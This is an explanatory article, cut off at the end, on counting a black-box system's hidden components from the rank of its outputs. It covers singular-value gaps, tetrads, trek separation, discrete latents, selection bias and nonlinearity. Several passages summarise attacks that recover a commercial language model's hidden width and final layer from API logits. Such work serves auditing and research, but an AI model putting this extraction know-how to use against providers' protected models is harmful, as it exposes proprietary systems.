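# Counting the hidden components of a black-box model from the rank of its outputs

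## What the rank of a matrix of outputs can reveal

Rank constraints are a way to estimate how many hidden parts a system has from its outputs alone. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows (or columns) that are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If all of a system's outputs depend linearly on a few hidden quantities, any table of them has a low rank, however large the table is. The system must have at least as many hidden quantities as the rank. Statisticians use this fact to look for unmeasured common causes. Physicists use it to find the size of networks in which they can measure only a few units, and since 2024 computer scientists have used it to measure commercial language models using only their outputs.

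Such a rank might bound the number of internal components of a neural network that contribute to its behaviour. A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, each of which computes one number, its activation, from the numbers it receives from other units. The owner of a network can read every activation, but most other people cannot. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, query a system with them and analyse the outputs. Seeing neuron activations, or the probabilities from which a model samples its output, already counts as grey-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies a similar division to investigations after an incident, where the typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator who needs the developer's cooperation for deeper access.

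Commercial language models are close to the black-box end. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most providers do not publish the architecture. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces, most interfaces also return only one number, the logarithm of that token's probability.

Suppose an investigator sends n queries to a system and records m numbers after each one. The answers form a matrix M with one row per output and one column per query. The investigator wants to know what the rank of M implies about the unrecorded parts of the system.

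### Four things to count

In the broadest sense, a hidden component is any internal part that the investigator cannot measure. Researchers count at least four different things that fit this definition.

The most literal count is the number of neurons. People who study systems that change over time instead count state variables, whose values at one moment, together with any later inputs, determine what the system does next. In *Detecting Hidden Units and Network Size from Perceptible Dynamics*, Haehne, Casadiego and colleagues (2021) consider a network of N units with one state variable each. Sensors measure only n of the units, and the paper estimates the number that are hidden, N − n. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) study a comparable quantity for text, the number of values needed to summarise a prompt so that a simple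 formula gives the probability of any continuation.

The dimension of a layer is the length of the list of numbers it passes to the next stage of the computation. For language models, the usual target is the width, which is the dimension of the last hidden vector. The model multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities. The vector is much shorter than the list of logits. The LLaMA models, for example, have widths from 4,096 to 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*).

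Latent common causes are unmeasured variables that influence several measured ones. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) describes a simple model in which each of four measured variables is a multiple of one unmeasured variable H plus independent noise: X_i = λ_i H + ε_i. H need not correspond to any physical part. In a questionnaire, for example, it could be a mood that affects several answers.

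These counts can differ greatly for the same model. Ellis and colleagues describe the standard language model as a stack of layers that all work on vectors of the same dimension, the model's width. Doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the number of neurons but leaves the width unchanged. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) give a similar warning about parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Most known language models of width 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, but a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could have many more at the same width.

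### The inequality

Suppose M = UV, where U is an m × h matrix and V is an h × n matrix. The number h is the inner dimension of the factorisation. Each column of V holds the values of h hidden variables for one query, and each row of U holds the weights of those variables in one output.

The first column of M equals U times the first column of V, which is a weighted sum of the h columns of U. The same is true of every other column of M. All n columns therefore lie in the space that the h columns of U span, and h vectors span a space of at most h dimensions. Hence

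rank(M) ≤ h.

Equality holds when U and V both have rank h. If V has rank h, its columns span the h-dimensional space, so the columns of M span the same space as the columns of U. That space has h dimensions if U also has rank h. Carlini and colleagues prove this result for a matrix of logits, and Haehne and colleagues use the same inequality for time series from a network.

The smallest useful example has three outputs and one hidden variable. Let the outputs be 1, 2 and 3 times the hidden variable, and let the hidden variable take the values 2, 1 and 4 in three queries:

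```
| 1 |                  | 2  1   4 |
| 2 |  ·  | 2 1 4 |  = | 4  2   8 |
| 3 |                  | 6  3  12 |
```

The second row is twice the first and the third is three times the first, so the rank is 1. Finlayson and colleagues illustrate the same situation with a toy language model that has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden vector with one entry. All its possible logits fall on a line in three-dimensional space.

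Now add a second hidden variable, with values 0, 1 and 1, which enters the first and third outputs:

```
| 1  1 |                   | 2  2   5 |
| 2  0 |  ·  | 2  1  4 | = | 4  2   8 |
| 3  1 |     | 0  1  1 |   | 6  4  13 |
```

The third row is the sum of the first two, which are not multiples of each other, so the rank is 2. If the outputs are linear in the hidden variables, an investigator who saw only the right-hand matrix could conclude that there are at least two hidden variables.

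The rank can also be less than h, the number of hidden variables. Suppose the second hidden variable instead takes the values 4, 2 and 8, always double the first. The rows of M become (6, 3, 12), (4, 2, 8) and (10, 5, 20), which are all multiples of (2, 1, 4), so the rank falls back to 1 although the system still has two hidden variables. A hidden variable that no output depends on also adds nothing to the rank. Rank is therefore a lower bound on h. If the rank is 50, the system has at least 50 hidden variables, but it could have 500.

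Any matrix of rank r factors into a product with inner dimension r, whatever process generated it, so a low rank alone does not establish that the system contains a bottleneck of that size. The outputs also do not determine the hidden variables themselves. For any invertible h × h matrix G, the product (UG)(G⁻¹V) equals UV, so M is equally consistent with the original hidden variables and with any invertible linear mixture of them. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recover the last layer of a language model only up to an unknown matrix G. Ni notes that in causal models this kind of mixing can change which measured variables appear to depend on which latent variable.

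### Singular values and the largest gap

Recorded outputs have a finite number of digits, and this rounding can change the rank of the matrix. Dividing the matrix with two hidden variables by 7 leaves its rank at 2, but rounding the result to two decimals gives the rows (0.29, 0.29, 0.71), (0.57, 0.29, 1.14) and (0.86, 0.57, 1.86). The third row should be the sum of the other two, but 0.29 + 0.29 is 0.58 where the third row has 0.57, and 0.71 + 1.14 is 1.85 where it has 1.86. No other weighted sum of the first two rows gives the third, so the rounded matrix has rank 3. An investigator who relied on this rank would wrongly report a third hidden variable.

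Singular values help estimate a matrix's rank despite rounding error and noise. Any matrix acts on vectors as a rotation, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation (counting reflections as rotations). The stretch factors are the singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ …, and the rank is the number of nonzero singular values. Rounding typically turns the zeros into small positive numbers, so analysts use the numerical rank, which counts only the singular values they judge to be clearly above rounding error and noise.

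Carlini et al. and Haehne et al. both make this judgement by sorting the singular values from largest to smallest and taking the rank to be the position j where the gap log σ_j − log σ_{j+1} is largest. Taking logarithms makes the gap depend on the ratio between neighbouring values, so a fall from 0.1 to 0.00003 counts as large even though the difference is less than 0.1. The results for the matrix above are as follows.

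| Entries of M/7 | σ₁ | σ₂ | σ₃ | σ₁/σ₂ | σ₂/σ₃ | Rank by largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.62 | 0.111 | 0 | 24 | infinite | 2 |
| Four decimals | 2.62 | 0.111 | 0.000028 | 24 | about 4,000 | 2 |
| Two decimals | 2.63 | 0.109 | 0.0054 | 24 | 20 | 1 |

The rule gives the right answer by a wide margin when the outputs have four decimals, but it misses a hidden variable when they have two. The second variable contributes so little to the outputs that the drop from σ₁ to σ₂ is larger than the drop from σ₂ to rounding error. The rule also always picks a position between two singular values, so it can never identify a matrix as having full rank.

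The main alternative is to count the singular values above a threshold. Rounding to two decimals changes each entry by at most 0.005, and errors of that size in a 3 × 3 matrix cannot move any singular value by more than 0.015. Two of the three singular values exceed 0.015, which is the correct count. The documentation of NumPy, a widely used numerical library, suggests a tolerance near the measurement uncertainty for data with such errors. NumPy's default threshold is the largest singular value times the larger dimension of the matrix times the relative precision of the number format, which allows only for the computer's own rounding.

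An earlier default tolerance for computing rank omitted the factor for the size of the matrix. Brett (2012), in *Matrix rank default tolerance*, tested it on 1,000 random matrices of 40 rows and 10 columns, each with one column equal to the sum of two others. It missed the rank deficiency in 9.8 percent of them, while the tolerance with the size factor missed none.

Neither rule helps much if the singular values decline smoothly. Golowich and colleagues found such a decline, close to a power law, in matrices of logits from the language model OLMo-7b, where rows stand for prompts and columns for continuations. A low-rank matrix approximates these data well, but the choice of cut-off depends on how much error the analyst will accept. (Statistical tests of rank make the treatment of noise more formal.)

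Precision also affected the result for GPT-2 Small, one of the models on which Carlini and colleagues checked their method. The model's width is 768, but the largest gap in the singular values gave 757. When they ran the model at higher precision, they found that it used all 768 dimensions, though the last dozen or so singular values were far smaller than the rest. Errors can also raise the count, because the rank is guaranteed not to exceed h only if the outputs obey the factorisation. Finlayson and colleagues calculate that 504 corrupted outputs would make a model of width 4,096 appear to have a width of 4,600.

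### The ceiling set by outputs and queries

A matrix with m rows and n columns cannot have a rank above the smaller of m and n. Together with the inequality, this gives

rank(M) ≤ min(m, n, h).

An investigator who records ten numbers from each of fifty queries can detect at most ten hidden components, even if the system has a million. A rank equal to m or n therefore gives little more than a lower bound on h. The rank is informative when it stops growing while the investigator keeps adding both outputs and queries.

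Carlini and colleagues show this with Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. Each new query added another sizeable singular value until there were 2,048, and further queries added no more. Fewer than 2,048 queries were therefore not enough to determine the width. The investigator also needs logits for more tokens than the width, but not for the whole vocabulary.

Meeting this requirement takes many samples when an interface returns one log-probability at a time. Ellis and colleagues had to keep sampling until the same tokens had appeared under different prompts, with the number of tokens and the number of prompts each at least as large as the width. For models with billions of parameters, they needed more than 200 billion tokens.

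In a system that changes over time, measurements at different moments can serve as separate rows, which raises the maximum possible rank without extra sensors. Haehne and colleagues simulated a linear network of 100 units and measured 30 of them at four time points per run. This gave 120 rows, enough for a rank of 100. Their estimate of the network's size rose with the number of runs and settled at 100 once there were more than 100 runs, implying 70 hidden units.

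### Three questions for every method

The last step of a language model is a matrix multiplication by design, so the factorisation of the logits is close to certain. It covers only that step, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend their attack past a single layer, because the rest of the model is nonlinear. For the networks of Haehne and colleagues, the factorisation is an approximation that holds near a fixed point or a reference trajectory. In Ni's example, it is an assumption about what causes the data, and it can be tested because it implies a constraint on the covariances, known as a tetrad constraint.

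The inner dimension is the model's width for a matrix of next-token logits, the number of state variables for a matrix of time series, and the number of latent common causes for a suitable block of covariances. None of these is a count of neurons, so a claim about neurons needs a separate argument that links them to the inner dimension.

The rank can be lower than the number of hidden variables if some of them vary together in all the queries, have no effect on the recorded outputs, or have an effect too weak to stand out from the noise. Better queries can separate variables that varied together, and more precise measurements can detect weak effects. But no number of queries will reveal a variable that never affects the recorded outputs.

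## Latent common causes in linear models: tetrads and trek separation

For about a century, statisticians have used rank constraints to look for latent common causes. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single unmeasured ability explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. His one-factor model, also used in Ni's example, is X_i = λ_i H + ε_i, where X_i is the score on test i, H is the ability, and the loading λ_i is the weight of H in that score.

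The table of scores has full rank because every score contains its own noise. Covariances between different scores avoid this problem. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. If H has variance 1, the covariance of two different scores is σ_ij = λ_i λ_j, since independent noise terms cancel on average. The noise affects only the variances, which lie on the diagonal of the covariance matrix, so researchers mostly compute ranks from blocks whose rows and columns stand for different variables.

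### Tetrad differences

With four tests, one such block has tests 1 and 2 as its rows and tests 3 and 4 as its columns:

```
| σ13  σ14 |   | λ1λ3  λ1λ4 |   | λ1 |
| σ23  σ24 | = | λ2λ3  λ2λ4 | = | λ2 | · | λ3  λ4 |
```

The block is a product with inner dimension 1, so its rank is 1 and its determinant, σ13σ24 − σ14σ23, is zero. This determinant is a tetrad difference. Four variables can be split into two pairs in three ways, so there are three tetrad differences. All three are zero because σ12σ34, σ13σ24 and σ14σ23 all equal λ1λ2λ3λ4.

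Suppose the loadings are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 and every score has variance 1, so that covariances are also correlations (written r). Adding a second factor, independent of the first, with loadings of 0.3 on test 1 and 0.5 on test 3 raises r13 by 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and leaves the other correlations unchanged.

| Product | One factor | Second factor on tests 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| r12 · r34 | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024 | 0.72 × 0.42 = 0.3024 |
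| r13 · r24 | 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024 | 0.78 × 0.48 = 0.3744 |
| r14 · r23 | 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024 | 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024 |

Two of the tetrad differences are now 0.072 in size, so one factor is not enough. The difference between the first and last products is still zero. This difference is the determinant of the block with tests 1 and 3 as rows and tests 2 and 4 as columns. A latent variable contributes to the covariances in a block only if it affects both a row test and a column test, and the second factor affects only the row tests.

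A measured variable can also make tetrads vanish, so vanishing tetrads do not prove that there is a latent variable. If test 1 were the only common cause of the other three tests, all three tetrad differences would vanish. But r23 would then equal r12 × r13 = 0.4536. In the one-factor example r23 is 0.56, so an investigator could rule this explanation out.

A 2 × 2 block can distinguish one factor from more than one, but it cannot show how many more. Showing that k factors are enough requires a block with more than k rows and more than k columns.

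### Trek separation

*Trek Separation for Gaussian Graphical Models* (Sullivant, Talaska and Draisma, 2010) extended the tetrad rule to blocks of any size and to any linear causal model without feedback loops. In such a model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes, called its parents, plus independent noise. The model's graph has an arrow from each parent to the variables it directly affects. The paper assumes normally distributed noise, but the covariances depend only on the weights and the noise variances.

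Dependence between two variables travels along treks. A trek from X to Y is a pair of directed paths that start at the same variable, one ending at X and the other at Y. Either path may have no arrows, so a direct effect X → Y is also a trek. Consider a graph with two latent variables, in which H1 influences X1, X2 and H2, and H2 influences X3 and X4:

```
   X1 ◄── H1 ──► H2 ──► X3
          │      │
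          ▼      ▼
          X2     X4
```

The only trek from X1 to X3 is X1 ← H1 → H2 → X3. Two treks connect X3 and X4. One starts at H2, and the other starts at H1 and passes through H2 on both sides.

The covariance of two variables is the sum of the contributions from all the treks between them. Each trek contributes the noise variance of its starting variable times the weights along its arrows. Suppose the loadings are still 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, H1 has variance 1, and H2 equals 0.8 times H1 plus noise of variance 0.36. The covariance of X1 and X3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. Two treks connect X3 and X4. The one starting at H2 contributes 0.36 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.1512, and the one starting at H1 contributes 0.8² × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.2688, so the covariance of X3 and X4 is 0.42.

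Let A and B be two groups of variables. A pair of sets (C_A, C_B) trek-separates A from B if every trek from A to B contains a variable of C_A on the path that ends in A, or a variable of C_B on the path that ends in B. Sullivant and colleagues proved the following theorem.

*The covariance block between A and B has rank at most r in every linear model on the graph if and only if some pair (C_A, C_B) with |C_A| + |C_B| ≤ r trek-separates A from B.*

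For any model on the graph, the rank is therefore at most the smallest value of |C_A| + |C_B|. The two are equal for all weights and noise variances except a set of measure zero. The proof uses Menger's theorem, by which the minimum number of points needed to block every route through a network equals the maximum number of routes that share no points.

In the example, every trek from {X1, X2} to {X3, X4} passes through H2 on the right-hand side. One variable is enough to separate the groups, so the block has rank 1 even though the system has two latent variables. The two products in the tetrad difference, 0.504 × 0.384 and 0.432 × 0.448, are both 0.1935. Regrouping the variables reveals the second latent variable. Between {X1, X3} and {X2, X4}, the treks X1 ← H1 → X2 and X3 ← H2 → X4 have no variable in common, so one variable cannot separate these groups. The tetrad difference is 0.3024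 − 0.1935 = 0.1089, so the rank is 2.

### One hundred hidden variables behind three

The rank of a block thus gives the size of the smallest separating set, which can be far smaller than the number of latent variables. Suppose a system has 100 independent hidden variables H1 to H100, each with variance 1, which act on the outputs only through three more hidden variables. M1 is the sum of H1 to H40, M2 is the sum of H31 to H70, and M3 is the sum of H61 to H100. Each of 20 outputs is a weighted sum of M1, M2 and M3 plus its own noise.

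Split the outputs into two groups of ten, and let W_A and W_B be the 10 × 3 matrices of their weights. The covariance block between the groups is

```
              | 40  10   0 |
Σ_AB  =  W_A ·| 10  40  10 |· W_Bᵀ
              |  0  10  40 |
```

The middle matrix contains the variances and covariances of M1, M2 and M3. For example, M1 and M2 share ten of the H variables, so their covariance is 10. The matrix has determinant 56,000, so its rank is 3, and the block also has rank 3 if both weight matrices do. The theorem gives the same answer, because every trek between the groups passes through M1, M2 or M3.

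More outputs would not help. The covariances depend on the 100 variables only through that 3 × 3 matrix, and five independent variables G1 to G5 can produce the same one: M1 = √30 G1 + √10 G2, M2 = √10 G2 + √20 G3 + √10 G4, and M3 = √10 G4 + √30 G5. If all the variables are normally distributed, the outputs of the two systems have exactly the same joint distribution. No statistical method could then tell 100 upstream variables from five, however many samples it had. (The last hidden vector of a language model is a bottleneck of this kind.)

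In this system the rank is still a valid lower bound on the number of latent variables, because the outputs do not influence one another. Direct effects between measured variables can raise the rank above the number of latent variables. If test 1 in the one-factor model also influences test 3 with weight 0.2, r13 rises to 0.83 and r23 to 0.704. The tetrad difference r13r24 − r14r23 is then about 0.018 instead of zero, so the block has rank 2 although there is only one latent variable. An investigator who wants a lower bound on hidden components must therefore either know that the measured quantities do not affect each other or allow for such effects in the graph.

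The theorem can also count one variable twice, once in C_A and once in C_B, so the rank of a block can exceed the number of distinct variables in the separating set. In an example that Sullivant and colleagues call a spider, a single central variable separates the two groups, but the block has rank 2. Some treks pass through the central variable on their way to A and others on their way to B, so it has to be counted in both sets.

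### Rank faithfulness

The theorem gives the ranks that a graph implies, but an investigator needs to infer the graph from the ranks. This inference requires rank faithfulness, the assumption that every low rank in the data follows from the graph and not from a coincidence of coefficients.

*A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple violation. X influences Y with weight a, Y influences Z with weight b, and X also influences Z directly with weight c. If ab + c = 0, the two effects of X on Z cancel, so the covariance of X and Z is zero and has rank 0. Similarly, if a second factor's loadings on all four tests are proportional to those of the first, the tetrad differences still vanish and the two factors look like one.

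Dong and colleagues note that the weights that cause such cancellations have measure zero, so weights drawn at random would almost never produce one. This argument is weaker for a tuned system, because an engineer may design a controller so that two effects cancel, and training could produce the same result. Near-cancellations also matter in practice, since with a limited sample they look the same as exact ones.

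These coincidences can only lower the rank. The inequality in the theorem holds for all weights, so the rank remains a lower bound on the size of the separating set even when rank faithfulness fails. That assumption matters for the algorithms that use low ranks to reconstruct a graph.

### From ranks to located latents

The rank of one block gives the size of a separating set but not its location in the graph, so algorithms compare the ranks of many blocks to locate latent variables.

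The simplest comparison uses pure indicators, which are measured variables whose only direct cause is a single latent. If three pure indicators share a latent, each one's covariance with any fourth variable that they do not influence is proportional to its loading, so all three tetrad differences vanish. Three variables that pass this test with every possible fourth variable probably share a parent. If six variables fall into two such triples, the algorithm reports two latents. It uses the ranks only to form the groups, then counts the groups to estimate the number of latents.

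Silva and colleagues (2006) developed an influential algorithm that groups variables by their tetrads, discards impure ones, then looks for causal links among the latents. Find One Factor Clusters (Kummerfeld and Ramsey, 2016) starts from pure triples and enlarges them. Huang, Low and colleagues (2022) report in *Latent Hierarchical Causal Structure Discovery with Rank Constraints* that both algorithms require every latent to have at least three pure measured indicators and every measured variable to have only one latent parent. Both also assume that no tetrad vanishes by coincidence. They can miss a latent with fewer than three pure indicators, so the number of groups may be too low.

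Huang and colleagues relax both requirements. In their model the measured variables still cannot influence anything, but they may have several latent parents, and the children of a latent may also be latent. The algorithm looks for sets of k latents that it cannot split further. Each set needs at least k + 1 pure children, whose only parents are in the set, and another k + 1 neighbours, so that the covariance block has the k + 1 rows and k + 1 columns it needs.

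The search starts with k = 1. In the paper's worked example, with 16 measured variables and ten latents, the covariance block between {X1, X2} and the other 14 variables has rank 1 instead of 2. The algorithm therefore places one latent above X1 and X2, replaces the two variables with this new parent, and keeps searching. To compute a rank that involves a latent, it uses the measured variables below that latent in its place. When it finds no more groups of rank 1, it tries k = 2, and after each success it goes back to k = 1.

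This greedy search can make mistakes. In another example, it places X9, X10 and X11 under one pair of latents, although the three variables belong to three different latents. A second phase removes each group in turn and searches again among its children, siblings and grandparents. A third phase corrects the links between latents and works out some of their directions.

Huang and colleagues prove that, under rank faithfulness and their conditions on the graph, the algorithm finds the right graph with unlimited data, up to changes that leave every rank the same. One of these changes merges certain latents into their parents, so the output has the fewest groups of latents that fit the ranks.

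They also tested the method on simulated data with normally distributed noise. The table gives the average percentage of groups of measured variables that each algorithm recovered exactly from 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 samples.

| True graph | Find One Factor Clusters | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of latents with pure indicators | 38, 65, 100 | 92, 100, 100 |
| Tree | 38, 75, 87 | 89, 100, 100 |
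| Hierarchy with several paths between variables | 12, 17, 29 | 70, 83, 86 |

Find One Factor Clusters did well with enough data on graphs that met its requirements and poorly on graphs that did not. The newer method was better throughout, but on the hierarchical graphs it still missed about one group in seven with 10,000 samples. Its score for all groups, including groups of latents, was 73 percent.

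Dong and colleagues allow measured variables to influence one another and latents. Their algorithm first uses ranks to find the pairs of measured variables that remain dependent whatever other measured variables it holds fixed. Latents can occur only where such pairs form dense clusters, so the algorithm searches only there. It looks for sets of k variables, some of which may be measured. If t of the k are measured, the set needs only k + 1 − t pure children and as many other neighbours. A final phase breaks up groups that the search wrongly merged.

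Every latent must have a measured variable below it and must belong to one of these sets. The method also assumes rank faithfulness, no feedback loops, and some limits on triangles and on variables with several causes. If a latent has too few children and neighbours, a graph without it can imply the same ranks. The output is then consistent with the data but omits the latent.

The simulated systems had on average 15 measured variables and four latents. Dong and colleagues scored the recovered links with F1, which combines the share of true links found with the share of reported links that are true. A perfect score is 1. With 10,000 samples, their method scored 0.98 on graphs based on trees and 0.80 on general graphs, where the method of Huang and colleagues scored 0.45. The score does not directly test the number of latents found, because when the output had too many, the team tried every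 selection of them and kept the one that best matched the truth.

All these systems are tiny compared with a modern neural network. Dong and colleagues estimate that checking every possible graph for their simulated systems would take 10⁶⁶ seconds. Their search is much faster, but its worst-case complexity includes the number of ways to choose k + 1 of the n measured variables. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, that is about 2 × 10²⁵.

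The team also applied the algorithm to nearly 20,000 responses to a personality questionnaire with 50 items, ten for each of five traits. The algorithm grouped most of the items for the same trait together, but it found no latent for neuroticism. The team suggests that one item, "I often feel blue", may capture the trait so well that it takes the latent's place, which would leave neuroticism out of the count of latents. There is no true graph to check this against.

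### Discrete latent variables

Covariances are less useful for variables with a few separate states, such as answers to a multiple-choice question. The table of joint probabilities takes their place. Suppose a latent variable L has two equally likely states, and two measured variables X1 and X2 each have three. In the first state of L, both take their three values with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In the second state, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If X1 and X2 are independent once L is fixed, their joint table is

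```
| 0.185  0.105  0.060 |
| 0.105  0.090  0.105 |
| 0.060  0.105  0.185 |
```

The first and third rows add up to 7/3 times the second, so the rank is 2. Each of the two states of L contributes a table of rank 1, the product of a column and a row of probabilities, and the joint table is the average of these two tables. L's effect on the measured variables need not be linear, since any dependence on a discrete variable is a list of probabilities for each state.

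This rank counts the states of the latent variables rather than the variables themselves. In *Learning Discrete Latent Variable Structures with Tensor Rank Conditions*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024) generalise the result to joint tables of three or more variables. Such a table is a tensor, an array with one index per variable, and its rank is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that add up to it. A rank-one tensor is a product of lists of numbers, one for each variable. Under their assumptions, the rank equals the number of joint states of the smallest set of variables that, when held fixed, makes all the measured variables independent of each other. A rank of 8 could therefore come from one latent variable with eight states or from three with two states each.

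To count latents, Chen and colleagues again group measured variables. They assume a form of faithfulness, at least three pure indicators per latent, no direct effects between measured variables, and more states for each measured variable than for any latent. If all latents have r states, the joint probability table of any two measured variables has rank r, so its rank gives the number of latent states. Three variables share a parent if the tensor they form with every possible fourth variable has rank r. The number of groups left after merging overlapping ones is the number of latents.

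Their simulations had two to four latents with three states each. In a four-latent graph with three indicators per latent, the algorithm missed 25 percent of the latents with 5,000 samples and 8 percent with 50,000, and it never added a false one. An earlier tetrad-based algorithm designed for linear models missed between 83 and 96 percent across all their tests.

According to Gu (2025), in *Unfolding Tensors to Identify the Graph in Discrete Latent Bipartite Graphical Models*, two pure indicators per latent are enough in models with one layer of latents and one layer of measured variables. Gu rearranges the joint probability table into a matrix, with the combined states of two measured variables as rows and those of all the other measured variables as columns. If each latent has s states, the matrix has rank at most s if and only if the two variables are pure indicators of the same latent.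 In an example with five measured variables and two latents, only two of the ten pairs pass this test, so the method finds two latents.

These models include restricted Boltzmann machines, a type of neural network in which hidden units connect only to visible ones. For such a network, the result gives the exact number of hidden units, even though their effects on the visible units are nonlinear. However, the standard version connects every hidden unit to every visible one, which leaves no pure indicators. Gu also assumes that the joint probabilities are known exactly. Estimating them is hard because the table of joint probabilities grows exponentially with the number of outputs, and 30 binary outputs have more than a billion joint states. In principle, smaller tables are enough if each covers twice as many measured variables as there are latents.

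### Selected samples

All these methods assume that the samples are drawn at random from the system. An investigator who chooses the queries, or discards some of the answers, may violate this assumption. Dai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Variable Causal Discovery under Selection Bias*, show that selection can produce the same low ranks as a latent common cause.

In one example, four variables X1 to X4 are independent and normally distributed, and an investigator keeps only the samples in which X1 − 2X2 + 3X3 − 4X4 lies between 3 and 10. If each variable has variance 1 and w_i is the weight of X_i in this sum, the covariance of two different variables among the kept samples is −c·w_i·w_j, where c is a positive constant that depends on the selection limits. All three products of covariances equal 24c², so every tetrad difference vanishes, as in Spearman's one-factor model, even though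 the system has no latent common cause.

Something similar could happen in a study of a language model. Suppose an investigator writes prompts with four parts, chooses the length of each part independently, and discards prompts whose total length falls outside a certain range. The four lengths are then correlated, and so are any outputs that depend on them. Filtering by the outputs, such as keeping only the prompts the model answered, can have the same effect. The rank of a covariance block is then not a lower bound on the number of latent common causes in the model.

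Dai and colleagues extend the trek separation theorem to this case, assuming that the variables follow a linear model with normally distributed noise before selection. Each of k selection rules keeps a sample if a weighted sum of the variables, possibly with noise, falls in an allowed set. To compute a rank, one adds the k sums to the graph as extra variables and includes them in both A and B. The rank is the smallest |C_A| + |C_B| among pairs (C_A, C_B) that trek-separate the enlarged groups, minus k. In the four-variable example, the selection sum separates the groups when it appears in both C_A and C_B, so the rank is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

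Ranks can sometimes show that selection took place. In variants of the spider graph, Dai and colleagues found combinations of ranks that no graph without selection could produce. They do not fully characterize when ranks can distinguish selection from latent common causes, and in the four-variable case the two give identical ranks. An investigator who controls the queries can more simply record the selection rule or avoid using one.

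The simulations in the paper had 5 to 20 latents with two or three measured indicators each. The new method recovered the links between latents better than three standard algorithms. But Dai and colleagues specified which indicators belonged to which latent, so the simulations did not test whether the method could count the latents. They also reanalysed the personality questionnaire that Dong and colleagues had used and found signs of selection on agreeableness, perhaps because agreeable people are more willing to fill in questionnaires. Some of the dependence that the earlier analysis attributed to latent traits may therefore come from who chose to respond.

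## When the relations are nonlinear

The trek separation theorem guarantees that a covariance rank never exceeds the size of the separating set, but only in a linear model. In a nonlinear model the rank can be too high. Let one latent variable z have a standard normal distribution, and let four outputs depend on it with independent noise:

X1 = z + ε1, X2 = z² + ε2, X3 = z + ε3, X4 = z² + ε4.

X1 and X3 have covariance 1, the variance of z. X2 and X4 have covariance 2, the variance of z². The other two covariances in the block equal the average of z³, which is zero because positive and negative values cancel.

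```
| σ13  σ14 |   | 1  0 |
| σ23  σ24 | = | 0  2 |
```

The block has rank 2, although the system has a single latent variable. The zeros do not cause this. If X2 and X4 depend on z + z² instead of z², the block has rows (1, 1) and (1, 3), and its rank is still 2. If each group contains outputs for z, z² and so on up to z^k, the rank rises to k.

Covariances cannot reveal the mistake, because a linear system with two independent latents, one of variance 1 behind X1 and X3 and one of variance 2 behind X2 and X4, has the same covariance block. In a nonlinear system, the rank is the number of linearly independent functions of the latents that reach both groups of outputs, so z and z² count as two.

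Both groups must contain a nonlinear output for this to happen. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two outputs have linear and quadratic terms in the latent and the other two are linear. Two of the three tetrad differences are nonzero, but the third, from the block with the quadratic outputs as rows and the linear outputs as columns, is still zero.

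No statistical method can correct the count without some restriction on the functions. Suppose a latent z is uniform between 0 and 1. Its odd-numbered decimal digits form one number and its even-numbered digits form another, and these two numbers are independent. One latent with irregular enough functions can therefore produce the same outputs as two latents, or as 100. Any lower bound above one requires an assumption that rules out such functions.

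Ying and colleagues propose a test of whether one latent is enough, based on bridge functions. A bridge function transforms one output so that its average matches another output's average at every value of the latent. In the example, X1² and X3², each minus the noise variance, have the same average as X2 for every z. If z explains all the dependence, these three quantities must also have the same average for every value of X4, which an investigator can check from data. A single latent therefore passes the test even though the covariance rank is 2. But the test works only with suitable outputs. For example, no function of X4 can match X1, because z² does not determine the sign of z. If the test fails, either one latent is not enough or no bridge functions exist, and the test does not count further latents.

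### Linearity below the separating set

*Calculation of Entailed Rank Constraints in Partially Non-Linear and Cyclic Models* (Spirtes, 2013) shows that the trek-separation bound on rank requires linearity in only one part of the graph. Let (C_A, C_B) trek-separate the output groups A and B. Every variable on a directed path from C_A to A must be a linear function of its parents on such paths, plus any function of its other parents and its noise. The same holds for paths from C_B to B, and no feedback loop may pass through these variables. The rank is then at most |C_A| + |C_B|, even if everything else, including the relations among the latents above the separating set, is nonlinear or cyclic.

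The proof is short when C_B is empty. The outputs in A then equal ΛC_A plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with B, where Λ is a matrix of weights. Hence

cov(A, B) = Λ · cov(C_A, B).

The inner dimension is the number of variables in C_A, whatever nonlinear relations produced the covariances in the right-hand factor. This also explains why one linear group was enough in the quadratic example. With z and z² in both groups, z alone does not meet the condition on either side, but the pair {z, z²} does, and it has size 2.

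The theorem therefore applies to the last hidden layer of a neural network if the outputs are linear in that layer. The covariance rank is then a lower bound on the layer's dimension, even if all earlier layers are nonlinear. An earlier layer could have a dimension smaller than the rank.

Spirtes tested the tetrad-based clustering algorithm of Silva and colleagues on both kinds of nonlinearity. Each simulated system had five latents, each with five measured children, plus four extra links that violated the algorithm's requirements. Spirtes added a cubic term to either the links between latents or the links from latents to outputs. The table gives the average number of clusters found over 100 data sets, where the correct number is five.

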